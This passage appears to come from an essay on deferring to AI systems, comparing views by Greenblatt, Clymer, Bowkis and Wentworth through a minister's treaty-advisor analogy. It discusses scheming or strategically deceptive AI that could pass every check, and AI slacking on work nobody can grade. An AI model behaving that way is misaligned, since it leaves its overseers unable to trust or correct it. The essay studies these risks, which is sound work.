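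Somebody still has to answer (b), though, and the senior diplomat has no scored record on twenty-year treaties either. Checkable advice would also be hard to separate from uncheckable advice, because the advisor's choice of which checkable facts to present could shape the minister's strategy. Greenblatt expects that organisations that refuse to defer to AI systems will find it increasingly hard to compete as those systems improve.

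Greenblatt prefers that people defer to AI in stages, handing over some tasks fully while keeping control of others. If AI systems were ready for everything except major strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until later systems had earned that trust too. Each generation of AI would also help make the next one more trustworthy. He calls the range of starting points from which this would work the "Basin of Good Deference", and admits that nobody knows how easy it is to reach. Even after people have deferred on almost everything else, he wants them to keep control of long-run decisions about values, so (c) would stay with the minister.

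Clymer has a similar plan, in which people hand over a task only when the AI systems are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. That standard also makes sense for the minister, whose alternative to the advisor is the diplomat. In one version, people ask the AI system whether they should trust it. This sounds circular, though Clymer also describes having AI systems research that question under supervision and log everything they do. People would then sample the logs, and anyone who thought of an objection could look up whether the systems had considered it. This would be a good check on how thorough the research was, but thorough research can still reach the wrong conclusion.

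Bowkis and colleagues point out that at each stage of such a plan, somebody has to combine the test results into an overall judgement that the next system is safe, and people are prone to systematic mistakes in such judgements. Trying the system out to see whether they were right could be catastrophic. Staged deference therefore postpones some uncheckable judgements without getting rid of them.

On this view, developers need to solve a large part of alignment before they hand over anything important. They must be confident that the system isn't scheming and that it tries hard on work nobody can grade. They can solve the rest later with the system's help. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) favours handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, but only once they are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested".

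John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic about delegation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he closely researched something in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or fridge, he thinks he would usually find faults that had made his life worse without his noticing. Companies have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment work to AI, because they don't understand what they want or know what to look for.

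Wentworth has also argued that one property is enough to block this kind of delegation if survival depends on it and people can't easily verify it. One of his examples is whether a system is strategically deceptive. The treaty might have such a property too. It could pass every check the staff thought of and then fail because nobody asked who would control the sluice gates in a war.

Values may be the hardest case. Wentworth says he couldn't write a test for which fridge is best by his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct. The minister would have the same trouble with a proof that rationing is worth the hardship.

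One commenter on the post reported the opposite experience with household goods. When they researched popular products, they mostly found clever features they hadn't noticed. People generally gain a great deal by deferring to others instead of reinventing everything, and a fridge with hidden faults is much better than no fridge. In the rule above, hidden faults usually make B smaller without making L large, so Wentworth's argument is weak against most everyday advice. It is much stronger when one hidden fault could be ruinous, because L is then enormous and p has to be close to 1.

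Even then, people can have useful evidence about a property they can't verify. Suppose the harm from a betrayal would be 50 times the benefit of good advice, so the minister needs to be 98% sure the advisor is honest. Tests that cut the estimated chance of deception from 5% to 1% would change the decision without proving honesty. Wentworth himself sees a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

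If Wentworth is right, using an AI system only as an advisor doesn't avoid the alignment problem, because a client who doesn't know what to look for can't tell good advice from bad. The minister would then do better to hire people who know how river treaties fail before paying for a more capable advisor.
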